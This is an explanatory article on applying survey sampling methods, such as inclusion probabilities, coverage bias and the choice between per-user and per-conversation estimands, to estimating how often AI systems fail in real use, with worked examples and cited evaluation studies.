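# Survey sampling methods for estimating how AI systems behave across users and settings

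## Background: estimating a population from a sample

Survey sampling is the branch of statistics used to learn about a large population from a small part of it. Statistical offices use it to estimate household incomes, and pollsters use it to estimate the vote. It has recently become relevant to artificial intelligence because people use the same AI system in very different ways, and nobody can check more than a small fraction of those uses by hand.

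Take an invented AI assistant that handles a million requests in a month: 700,000 casual chats, 250,000 coding tasks and 50,000 medical questions. It fails on 2% of the chats, 10% of the coding tasks and 20% of the medical questions. Its overall failure rate is the average of the three, weighted by their shares of use:

$$0.70 \times 2\% + 0.25 \times 10\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 4.9\%$$

An evaluator who writes 100 test prompts of each kind and averages the results should expect a failure rate of about 10.7%, more than double the true figure. This happens even if the grading is flawless, because medical questions make up a third of the test but only a twentieth of actual use. Estimation is harder in practice because the evaluator doesn't know the three failure rates at the start, and often doesn't know each kind's share of use either.

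### Populations, frames and simple random samples

The phrase "the assistant's failure rate" is ambiguous until the evaluator specifies a target population and an estimand. The *target population* is the full set of users, interactions or settings that the evaluator wants to describe. An *interaction* is one use of an AI system by one user for one task in one setting. The *estimand* is the exact quantity to estimate, including whom it covers and how the evaluator counts units. In the example, it is the share of last month's million interactions that failed, with each interaction counted once. Counting each user once would define a different estimand, which may well have a different value.

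The *sampling frame* is the list, log or procedure the evaluator draws the sample from, such as the company's log of requests. The *inclusion probability* of unit $k$, written $\pi_k$, is the chance that the unit enters the sample under the design. A *probability sample* is one in which every unit of the population has a known inclusion probability above zero.

Simple random sampling is the plainest case. Every possible set of $n$ units out of $N$ has the same chance of selection, so every unit has inclusion probability $n/N$. The sample mean $\bar{y}$ then estimates the population mean, with standard error

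$$SE(\bar{y}) = s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{N}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation in the sample. For a yes-or-no outcome such as failure, $s$ is close to $\sqrt{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}$. The usual 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean.

Suppose the evaluator grades 400 of the million interactions and finds a failure rate of 4.9%. Then $s$ is about 0.216, the standard error is 1.08 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 2.8% to 7.0%. Halving the standard error requires grading four times as many interactions. Population size has little effect on the standard error. Grading 400 interactions out of 10,000 would give a standard error of 1.06 points, almost the same as grading 400 out of a million.

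However, the same 400 interactions will include only about 20 medical questions, and the failure rate among those 20 has a standard error of roughly nine percentage points. An evaluator who cares about medical answers therefore has good reason to sample medical questions at a higher rate than they occur in use. The plain sample mean then misestimates the overall failure rate, as it did in the 100-of-each test, because the mix of questions in the sample differs from the mix in use.

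### The Horvitz-Thompson estimator

The standard repair comes from Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. It divides each observed value by that unit's inclusion probability before adding up. For the population mean, with $S$ the sample,

$$\hat{\theta}_{HT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k \in S} \frac{y_k}{\pi_k}$$

We can check this by listing every possible sample from a population of five interactions, made up of four chats and one medical question. The AI failed on the medical question and the fourth chat, so the true failure rate is 2/5, or 0.4. The evaluator can grade only two interactions, so they always grade the medical question ($\pi = 1$) and pick one chat at random ($\pi = 1/4$ for each chat). This gives four equally likely samples.

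| Chat drawn alongside the medical question | Plain sample mean | Horvitz-Thompson estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat 1 (no failure) | 0.5 | (1/1 + 0/0.25) / 5 = 0.2 |
| Chat 2 (no failure) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chat 3 (no failure) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chat 4 (failure) | 1.0 | (1/1 + 1/0.25) / 5 = 1.0 |
| Average over the four samples | 0.625 | 0.4 |

The plain mean is too high on average because it gives the medical question half of the total weight, although that question makes up only a fifth of the population. Dividing each sampled value by its inclusion probability makes the one sampled chat count as four chats and the medical question count as one question.

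To prove this in general, let $\delta_k$ equal 1 if unit $k$ enters the sample and 0 otherwise, so that the expected value of $\delta_k$ is $\pi_k$. The estimator of the total is the sum of $y_k\delta_k/\pi_k$ over the whole population. Its expected value is the sum of $y_k\pi_k/\pi_k$, which is the sum of the $y_k$. The proof does not depend on how failures are spread through the population.

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value. In the table, the true value is 0.4, but the estimate is always either 0.2 or 1.0. If the evaluator drew two chats instead of one, the estimate would be 0.2 or 0.6, always within 0.2 of the true value. The proof also requires every $\pi_k$ to be above zero. If the fourth chat is missing from the log, the evaluator draws from the other three, and every possible sample gives the same wrong estimate of 0.2. This is coverage error.

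The variance of the estimated total depends also on $\pi_{ij}$, the chance that units $i$ and $j$ enter the sample together:

$$V = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} (\pi_{ij} - \pi_i\pi_j)\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}\,\frac{y_j}{\pi_j}$$

Under simple random sampling this reduces to $N^2(1 - n/N)S^2/n$, where $S^2$ is now the population variance. This is the earlier standard error squared, then multiplied by $N^2$ because the estimate is a total. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* shows that, with a fixed sample size, the variance would be zero if the inclusion probabilities were exactly proportional to the outcome. Nobody knows the outcomes beforehand, so statisticians base the probabilities on a recorded quantity that they expect to track them. Probabilities that work well for one outcome can work badly for another. For example, a sample weighted towards long coding sessions may be excellent for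 counting bugs but poor for measuring flattery.

Picking some units more often than others is therefore not a flaw in itself. In *Design-based and model-based inference in survey sampling*, Gregoire objects to the term "biased sampling" because, as long as every unit has some chance of selection, bias is a property of the estimator, not of how units are selected.

### Neyman's case against the hand-picked sample

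Statisticians did not always accept that a sample must be selected at random. The survey statistician Ken Brewer recounts that in 1925 the International Statistical Institute adopted a resolution accepting both random selection and purposive selection, in which an expert picks units so that the sample resembles the population.

Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, argued against purposive selection, using a case from Italy. The statisticians Gini and Galvani had to choose about 15% of the 1921 census sheets to keep before the rest were destroyed. They picked 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample's averages on seven characteristics, including birth rate, were close to the national averages. The sample matched the country well on those seven averages but often poorly on the averages of other characteristics. The match was even worse for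 whole distributions, including those of the seven characteristics.

Neyman objected to purposive selection in general because its estimates assume that the quantity of interest varies linearly with the matched characteristic. When he plotted average income against birth rate for the Italian districts, the relationship was far from linear. He could check this only because he had the full census, which sampling is meant to make unnecessary. He granted that purposive selection sometimes gives perfect results, but attributed them to the investigator's intuition and good luck.

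His alternative was to divide the population into groups, called strata, and draw at random within each. In the same paper, he worked out how many units to take from each stratum. He also used the word "representative" to describe the method rather than the sample. He called a method representative if it lets the statistician say how often the resulting intervals will miss the true value, whatever the population looks like.

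He also wanted the sampling units to be small and numerous. Choosing 29 huge districts was like staking £100 on a single even-odds bet. A gambler who instead makes a hundred separate £1 bets will almost surely finish within £15 or £20 of the starting sum. On his advice, a survey of Polish workers divided the country into 113 strata containing 123,383 small districts, and drew 1,621 of the districts at random.

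A set of test prompts chosen to match the topics of real use has much the same limitation as the Italian sample. It matches the population on topic, but the evaluator doesn't know whether it also matches on length, language or difficulty.

### Size without randomness: the 1936 poll

A very large sample can still give a wrong estimate. The best-known example came two years after Neyman's paper, when the American magazine The Literary Digest mailed about 10 million ballots before the presidential election and got nearly 2.4 million back. Its article *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897* (1936) printed the counts as "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". Landon had 54% of the returned ballots and Roosevelt 41%, but Roosevelt won the election with 61% of the vote.

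If the returned ballots had been a simple random sample of voters, the standard error on Roosevelt's share would have been about 0.03 percentage points. The actual error was 20 points, more than 600 times as large.

Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, finds that self-selection was a larger problem than the mailing list, which textbooks usually blame. Roosevelt's supporters mostly did not send their ballots back, while Landon's did. The list drew heavily on telephone directories and car registrations, and so supposedly on the well-off, but Lusinchi finds that this does not explain the poll's error. A Gallup poll of May 1937 found that people with telephones and cars had backed Roosevelt. The Gallup evidence has its own weaknesses, since the poll used a quota sample and relied on people's memory of a vote six months earlier. But it fits with something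 the magazine's editors noticed at the time. They had polled between a third and all of the registered voters in Chicago, Scranton and Allentown, and the results there were no different.

### Two families of error

Survey researchers divide errors into two groups. Errors of representation affect which units end up in the sample. They arise when the list used to draw the sample leaves people out, when chance makes the sample differ from the population, or when people do not answer. Errors of measurement affect what the researcher learns from each unit, for instance when a question is badly worded. *The total survey error framework*, part of an online textbook of social research, stresses that reducing one kind of error does not reduce the other.

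In AI evaluation, the grader is an obvious source of measurement error. Suppose the evaluator of the invented assistant uses an automated grader that catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 3% of good answers. Even with a perfect random sample, the estimated failure rate will average $0.049 \times 0.80 + 0.951 \times 0.03$, or about 6.8%, when the true rate is 4.9%. With 400 graded interactions, this bias of 1.9 points is not much larger than the standard error. With 40,000, the standard error falls to about 0.1 points, and the bias makes up nearly all of the error.

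The two families also overlap more than in an opinion poll, because the people who rate AI outputs are themselves a sample of possible raters. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) notes that the outputs or the human raters in a laboratory study can differ from those in deployment, and treats both differences as the kind of threat survey researchers have long studied.

### Randomness from the design or from a model

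A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary, and there are two accounts of where that variation comes from. In *design-based inference*, the population is fixed, including whether each interaction failed, and the only randomness is in which units the evaluator draws. The table of four samples above is a small example of this approach.

In *model-based inference*, the evaluator treats the outcomes themselves as random draws from an assumed statistical model and uses the sample to fit that model. Royall explains in *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory* that estimating a population mean amounts to predicting the values of the units outside the sample. The inference then depends mainly on whether the model is right, rather than on the selection probabilities.

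The design-based account is attractive, as Neyman saw, because it requires no beliefs about the population. It also has limits, which *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* sets out. Its intervals are approximations that hold for large samples. With 50 graded interactions and no failures, $s$ is zero and the 95% interval shrinks to the single point 0%, which is absurd. This limit matters for AI evaluation, where low failure rates are common. The design-based account also cannot handle nonresponse without a statistical model, and it has no procedure for samples whose inclusion probabilities are unknown.

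### How AI evaluation differs from a questionnaire

A person usually answers a questionnaire once, but the natural unit for sampling an AI system's behavior is the interaction, and one heavy user may account for thousands of them.

The answers are also random, unlike a person's age or income. Design-based theory treats $y_k$ as a fixed number, but a language model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. An evaluator using logged traffic can treat the recorded response as fixed, but one using a benchmark (a standard set of test items) has to decide whether $y_k$ means one particular answer or the chance of success over many runs. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, gives an example where this matters. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are valid.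 Their results on the table problems varied less between runs of the same question, but more from question to question, than their results on the arguments.

A developer may replace the model after researchers draw the sample but before they publish the result. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, see an advantage here for the design-based view, since a statement about a fixed set of interactions stays meaningful however users and systems change afterwards. That seems right, but the advantage is modest, because the interval covers only that fixed set and the design gives no basis for applying it to the next version of the system.

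The most serious difference is that most benchmarks are collections of items that somebody wrote or gathered, with no inclusion probabilities. NIST separates *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on exactly those items, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For most purposes, the wider interval better reflects the uncertainty. But it treats the questions as draws from a larger population when nobody made such a draw, so it is model-based inference and its validity depends on that assumption. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that researchers justify how they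 sampled a benchmark's problems and discuss how a convenience sample affects their conclusions.

Samples of real traffic can have the same problem, because interactions often reach a human grader through a complaint or a flag. Kawano and colleagues tested the effect of such selection on PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which users rated every response, so the true averages are known. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, and computed averages as if the samples were random. The correlation between a response's rating and its presence in the sample was tiny, about 0.03 when they labelled 5% of the data. Yet the bias did not shrink as they labelled more, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time. They note that adding an automated predictor of the ratings would not fix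 this, because the labelled responses are also a biased sample of the predictor's errors.

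## Choosing the population and the unit of measurement

Before drawing a sample, an evaluator must decide what the estimate will describe. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's rule, as recounted in *Sampling and weighting of the Austrian Psychiatric Prevalence Survey (APPS)*, was to define a population by its content, units, extent and time. His example was a consumer survey of all persons, in family units, in the United States, in 1965. For an AI system, the content might be requests for medical advice, the unit one conversation, the extent all British users with an account, and the time March 2026.

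Changing any of the four can change the answer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a study of ChatGPT traffic, leaves out business accounts and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so its failure rates apply only to the remaining traffic. The unit is probably the easiest of the four to overlook, because a percentage looks the same whatever unit it is based on.

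### One week, three failure rates

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users. The 900 light users have 2 conversations a week each, and 1% of those conversations fail. The 100 heavy users have 82 each, and 5% fail.

| | Light users | Heavy users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Conversations in the week | 1,800 | 8,200 | 10,000 |
| Expected failures | 18 | 410 | 428 |
| Share of users who meet at least one failure | 2.0% | 98.5% | 11.6% |

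"How often does the assistant fail?" now has at least three correct answers. It fails in 4.28% of conversations. The average user's failure rate is $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 5\%$, or 1.4%. And about 11.6% of users meet at least one failure during the week. In general, if user $i$ of $U$ users has $m_i$ conversations with failure rate $p_i$, the three estimands are

$$\theta_{conv} = \frac{\sum_i m_i p_i}{\sum_i m_i}, \qquad \theta_{user} = \frac{1}{U}\sum_i p_i, \qquad \theta_{any} = \frac{1}{U}\sum_i \left[1 - (1-p_i)^{m_i}\right]$$

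The conversation rate and the user average use the same failure rates and differ only in how much weight each user gets. The gap between them equals the covariance of $m_i$ and $p_i$ across users, divided by the average number of conversations. Here the gap is 0.288/10, or 2.88 percentage points. If heavy and light users had the same failure rate, the gap would be zero.

The share of users affected also depends on how failures cluster. The 11.6% figure assumes that each conversation fails independently of the user's others. If all of a user's conversations in a given week succeeded or failed together, only 1.4% of users would encounter a failure. Extending the period to four weeks, with independent failures, raises the share of users affected to about 17% but leaves the conversation rate and the user average unchanged.

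A company deciding how many staff it needs to review failed conversations should use the conversation rate. The user average better describes a typical customer's experience. A regulator counting the people exposed to a harmful answer needs the share of users affected.

Medical statisticians met the same problem in cluster-randomised trials, where researchers assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* gives a fictional example where the treatment effect is 5 in three clusters of 10 people and 1 in three clusters of 100. The average effect is 1.4 if every participant has equal weight and 3 if every cluster does. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* uses the term "informative cluster size" for cases where outcomes or treatment effects depend on how many people a cluster contains. The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus guideline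 for such trials, treats the choice of weights as part of defining the summary, and notes that investigators can also give equal weight to periods, such as months.

An AI user is a cluster of conversations in this sense, and cluster size often appears to be informative in logs of real use. WildChat is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that more than a third of WildChat's English-language conversations involve generating fiction, and that heavy users dominate this activity. One user reworked the same time-travel story in more than 30 conversations. The share of users who generate fiction may therefore differ considerably from the share of conversations that involve it.

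In the invented week, heavy users fail more often, but the opposite can happen. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that more active users completed more of their tasks. A success rate per conversation would therefore be higher than one per user. They used a third weighting, averaging within each user's day, then over that user's active days, then over users, so a day with twenty conversations counted no more than a day with one. The finding about success is somewhat uncertain because a language model judged whether each task was complete, two human annotators checking a sample agreed with each other on only 62% of it, and the label seems to reflect partly how concrete the user's request was.

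### OpenAI's figures per user and per message

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave prevalence estimates in two units.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

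*OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% of them is at least 1.2 million people. A reader who saw only that one message in 2,000 contained signs of suicidal thoughts could easily miss how many people were involved.

In the suicide row, the two figures differ in definition as well as unit. OpenAI counted only users who showed explicit signs, but counted messages with either explicit or implicit signs. In the other two rows the definitions appear to match, so the ratio of the message figure to the user figure is somewhat informative. If both psychosis figures cover the same week, users who showed signs of psychosis sent, on average, about a seventh as many messages with those signs as the average user sent messages of any kind. Because the published figures are heavily rounded,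 the true fraction could be anywhere from about a fifteenth to a quarter.

An average of this kind also doesn't show how unevenly the messages are spread across users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) ran automated classifiers for emotional content on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users. For most classifiers, most users rarely triggered the classifier, but a small number did so in more than half of their conversations.

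Classification errors also affect the two units differently. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one ordinary message in 100,000, and a single flag is enough to count the user. Among users who send 70 messages a week, false alarms alone would put about 0.07% of users in the psychosis group, which equals OpenAI's figure for users. They would flag only 0.001% of messages, a tenth of OpenAI's figure for messages. The error rate in this example is invented. OpenAI does not publish its own error rates, but warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers considerably.

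The figures in the table describe how often a situation arises, not how often ChatGPT responds badly in it. That failure rate is a separate estimand, with its own denominator.

### Why the user belongs in the unit

Besides affecting how much a conversation counts, users affect whether the system succeeds, because they decide what to tell it and what to do with its answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this effect in a randomised study of medical decisions, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026).

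Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a good answer might name. Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and matched each group to the country's demographics. They randomly assigned 340 people to use GPT-4o, 343 to Llama 3 and 314 to Command R+. The other 301 formed a control group and could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each person worked through one or two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

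| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated users (a model playing the patient) | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group chose a course of action about as well as the people with models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

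The losses came in two stages. When participants described the scenario in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when the models were given the full text. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, so participants had to choose between them without medical training.

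"GPT-4o's accuracy on these scenarios" and "the accuracy of a UK adult who consults GPT-4o about them" are therefore different estimands, even though the model and the tasks are the same. Simulated users were poor substitutes for real participants. They performed better on average, and their scores for naming conditions in each scenario were unrelated to the real participants' scores.

The size of the gap is harder to generalize to current use. The participants acted out written scenarios, and the researchers told them to use a chatbot, whereas people who consult one about their own symptoms have chosen to. The ten scenarios were not sampled from the medical questions people ask. The models date from 2024, and today's are much stronger. Better models could reduce the first loss by asking for missing details, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will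 lead to better results for real users. Finding out would require testing the new models with users.

### Averages, subgroups and the worst-off group

Even when the unit includes the user, the evaluator has to decide whether to report one number or several. In the invented week, 900 users have a failure rate of 1% and 100 have a rate of 5%, so the average across users is 1.4%, although no individual user has that rate.

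The choice can decide whether a change counts as an improvement. Suppose an update cuts light users' failure rate from 1% to 0.5% but raises heavy users' rate from 5% to 6%.

| Estimand | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User average | 1.4% | 1.05% |
| Share of users affected in a week | 11.6% | 10.8% |
| Conversation rate | 4.28% | 5.01% |
| Rate in the worst-off group | 5% | 6% |

The first two rows favour the update and the last two weigh against it. More data would not resolve this, because the disagreement is about whose failures should count, and how much.

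Differences between users also seem to last. Hicke and Tomlinson found that, from early on, people who became heavy Copilot users behaved differently from light users, and that differences between activity levels were about ten times as large as changes in individual users over time. An evaluator therefore can't assume that light users will soon behave like heavy ones.

In *Representation in AI Evaluations*, Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) recommend asking what and whom a test set should represent. One of their examples is a filter for hate speech in Portuguese, which has to work wherever people speak the language. A random sample of Portuguese posts would be mostly Brazilian, so the overall score would depend mostly on how well the filter handles Brazilian usage. The word "bicha" is a slur in Brazil but means a queue in Portugal. A filter that flagged every use of it could do well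 on the sample and still block harmless posts in Portugal. Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues argue that the amount of test material a community needs isn't necessarily proportional to its population.

In another of their examples, a model for reading street signs must work well in the United States, Indonesia, Japan and Britain before its release. No average can express that requirement, since good results in three countries can hide a bad result in the fourth. The natural estimand is the highest group failure rate,

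$$\theta_{worst} = \max_g \theta_g$$

The highest failure rate observed across several groups tends to overstate the true highest rate. If ten groups all have a true failure rate of 5% and an evaluator grades 100 interactions from each, the highest observed rate will average about 8.6% by chance alone. The evaluator can avoid this bias by using one sample to find the worst-looking group and a fresh sample to estimate its rate. The worst-group rate also depends on how the groups are defined. Splitting a group can never lower the highest rate and will often raise it, so a worst-group rate means little without a list of the groups.

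### What "representative" can mean

Evaluators often settle these questions simply by calling a sample representative. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, call the term a "suitcase word" because people pack so many meanings into it. The statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller identified six meanings around 1980, and Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, apply them to AI datasets. The examples below use the assistant from the background section, whose use is 70% casual chats, 25% coding tasks and 5% medical questions.

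| Meaning | Example |
|---|---|
| Praise without evidence | A benchmark's creators call its questions representative and give no reason |
| No selective forces | 100 requests drawn at random from the log |
| A miniature of the population | 70 chats, 25 coding tasks and 5 medical questions |
| Typical or ideal cases | One average request of each kind |
| Coverage | 100 requests of each kind |
| Shorthand for a sampling method | A design that the paper goes on to specify |

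Some researchers still describe datasets as representative without supporting the claim. For example, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found a 2021 dataset of questions from Wikipedia that is described in its documentation as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information".

The miniature and coverage conflict the most. A miniature of 100 requests has the right mix but only five medical questions, too few to learn much about medical answers. A coverage sample includes enough of them, but its unweighted average badly overstates the failure rate, as the background section showed. Weighting each kind of request by its share of use corrects this and lets one sample serve both purposes, but only if the evaluator knows those shares.

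Another weakness of a miniature, which Neyman found in the Italian census sample, is that it can match the population on some characteristics but not on others. Chasalow and Levy say the idea is attractive because a sample that matched on everything could answer any later question. They consider such a sample impossible, since nobody can check every variable, let alone every combination of variables.

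It helps to define the population in specific terms. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (Truong, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study of school social workers who use chatbots, has evaluators write down the intended users, the capability under test and the features that every test prompt must have. It then scores coverage and realism separately, and a test set can do well on one and badly on the other. Coverage depends on how many of the relevant kinds of case, such as those involving a teacher or a guardian, have enough examples. Realism measures how closely the prompts resemble ones from real social workers.

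Kish thought it was easier to avoid the term "representative sampling". That seems right for reports of AI evaluations, where readers would learn more from a sentence stating the population, the unit and the method of selection.

### Whether a sample should be representative at all

Some researchers reject the aim of representativeness as well as the word. Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013), in *Why representativeness should be avoided*, observe that immunologists deliberately choose very unrepresentative hamsters. In their view, scientists seek general statements about how nature works and get them from careful comparisons, while a survey describes only one population at one time.

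The argument is strong when the question is how one thing depends on another, such as whether an assistant fails more often in long conversations. Suppose only 1% of conversations run past 50 turns, and the true failure rates are 20% for these long conversations and 5% for the rest. A simple random sample of 400 will contain about four long conversations, and the estimated difference in failure rates will have a standard error of about 20 percentage points. With 200 long and 200 short conversations, the standard error falls to about 3 points.

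But the plain average of that second sample is 12.5%, while the assistant's overall failure rate is 5.15%. Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, argue that Rothman and his co-authors conflate two purposes: learning how an effect varies with other factors, and estimating its size in a particular population. The unrepresentative sample is better for the first purpose. The second requires either a sample that matches the population on the factors that alter the effect, or separate knowledge of how common those factors are.

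AI safety researchers stress-test models for a similar reason. Random conversations are nearly useless for finding out whether attackers can get a model to explain how to build a weapon, because hardly any contain an attempt. Deliberately searching for the worst inputs is far more efficient, and one success proves that the failure is possible. OpenAI says it chooses mental-health test cases that are likely to cause bad responses because a test on which a model already does nearly perfectly leaves no room to measure progress. It also warns that the error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic.

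OpenAI's figures suggest that improvement measured on a test set may not match improvement in actual traffic. From the previous GPT-5 model to the updated one, the share of responses that fell short dropped by 89% on the mental-health test, 61% on the suicide test and 94% on the emotional-reliance test. OpenAI estimated that the reductions in actual traffic were 65%, 65% and about 80%. Both measures showed improvement in all three areas, but the tests overstated it for mental health and emotional reliance.

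Claims about prevalence need a sample that supports inference to the population, and this is the reply to Rothman and his co-authors. Elwood (2013), in *On representativeness*, agrees with much of their argument but calls representativeness "critical" when a study measures how frequent something is. Rothman and his co-authors themselves make an exception for opinion polls and public health in *Why representativeness should be avoided*. *Applying results from clinical trials* gives the example of tranexamic acid, a drug for trauma patients. A randomised trial can show whether the drug works even if its patients are not representative, but a representative survey is needed to find out what proportion of trauma patients received it.

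Relying on volunteers can distort comparisons too. Chiolero (2026), in *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, describes the UK Biobank, a health study that only 5.5% of the nine million people invited joined. When researchers reweighted the participants to resemble the population, they found that nearly all the associations they checked had been biased, and some changed sign. This weakens the case against requiring representative samples in observational studies. The problem matters less in a randomised study like that of Bean and colleagues, where volunteering could not create differences between the arms, although it might have affected their size.

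How often a system fails in use is a prevalence question, and so is whether a failure is rare. A search that finds a failure proves that the failure is possible. A search that finds none proves much less. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), $Q$ is the distribution of test prompts and $P$ the distribution of prompts in deployment, and a clean result under $Q$ implies nothing about $P$ without an assumption linking the two. One such assumption would be that no kind of prompt is more than $w$ times as common in deployment as in the test. Then

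$$P(\text{harm}) \le w \times Q(\text{harm})$$

If 1,000 random draws from $Q$ produce no harmful response, the 95% upper limit on $Q(\text{harm})$ is about 0.3%. With $w = 10$, the limit for deployment is about 3%. If real users send a kind of prompt that the test lacks entirely, no finite $w$ exists, so the test gives no limit for deployment.

The same paper compares two public sets of harmful prompts with a sample of ordinary chatbot traffic and finds that the sets differ measurably from the traffic. The researchers acknowledge that the sets could still be close to what real attackers send. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and they know of none.

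## Lists and logs from which AI use can be sampled

Nobody has a sampling frame that covers all AI use. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users of seven AI chat platforms and recruited them mainly through Reddit because "no comprehensive sampling frame exists for the population of interest". Evaluators have to work from partial lists, such as one company's logs or a classification of jobs. The error in the results depends on how much use the list misses and how much that use differs from the use it covers.

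### Coverage bias

Let $W$ be the share of the target population outside the frame, $\bar{Y}_C$ the failure rate among covered interactions and $\bar{Y}_U$ the rate among uncovered ones. The true rate is

$$\bar{Y} = (1-W)\,\bar{Y}_C + W\,\bar{Y}_U$$

A random sample from the frame estimates $\bar{Y}_C$. Subtracting the true rate from it gives the coverage bias:

$$\bar{Y}_C - \bar{Y} = W\,(\bar{Y}_C - \bar{Y}_U)$$

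Suppose 30% of an assistant's use is not logged, and the assistant fails in 2% of logged interactions and 6% of the others. The true failure rate is $0.7 \times 2\% + 0.3 \times 6\%$, or 3.2%, so an estimate from the logs alone has a bias of $0.3 \times (2 - 6)$, or −1.2 percentage points. Grading more logged interactions does not reduce this bias, because it does not depend on the sample size.

| Logged interactions graded | Typical estimate | 95% interval | Contains the true 3.2%? |
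|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2% | 0.6% to 3.4% | Yes |
| 10,000 | 2% | 1.7% to 2.3% | No |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 1.97% to 2.03% | No |

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator can't repair this, because the missing interactions have an inclusion probability of zero.

The bias is zero if covered and uncovered use have the same failure rate, so the same frame can be adequate for some outcomes and poor for others. The bias can also change over time. If the uncovered share grew from 30% to 50% and both failure rates stayed the same, the true rate would rise from 3.2% to 4%, while the estimate from the logs would stay at 2%.

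When an outcome is rare, leaving even a tiny share of messages out of the data can greatly bias the estimate. Suppose a provider removes banned accounts from its research data. Those accounts sent only 0.1% of messages, but half of their messages broke the rules, compared with 0.05% of everyone else's. The true violation rate is about 0.1%, but the estimate from the research data would be 0.05%.

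### What the providers' logs cover

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified a random sample of messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025. *What ChatGPT Users Want* gives the sample size as 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations. The frame included only consumer accounts. It left out business and education accounts, people under 18 and anyone not logged in, as United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* notes.

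These exclusions affect the study's best-known result, that most ChatGPT use is unrelated to work. *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* gives the non-work share as 72.2% of messages in June 2025 and suggests that the missing business accounts may explain part of that figure. If, for example, business accounts sent a tenth of all messages and 95% of those were for work, the non-work share across all accounts would be $0.9 \times 72.2\% + 0.1 \times 5\%$, or about 65%.

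Chatterji and colleagues argue that, because ChatGPT has far more users than other chatbots, their data should better represent the average chatbot user. The coverage formula partly supports this, since $W$ is smaller for a larger provider. The argument works for consumer chat but is much weaker for AI use at work, where the excluded accounts matter most.

Only 4.2% of messages in the ChatGPT study involved programming. By contrast, Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and 52% of enterprise conversations through its programming interface (API). Those occupations make up 3.4% of US employment. The ChatGPT and Claude figures use different units and categories, so they are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough that the two companies' users probably differ.

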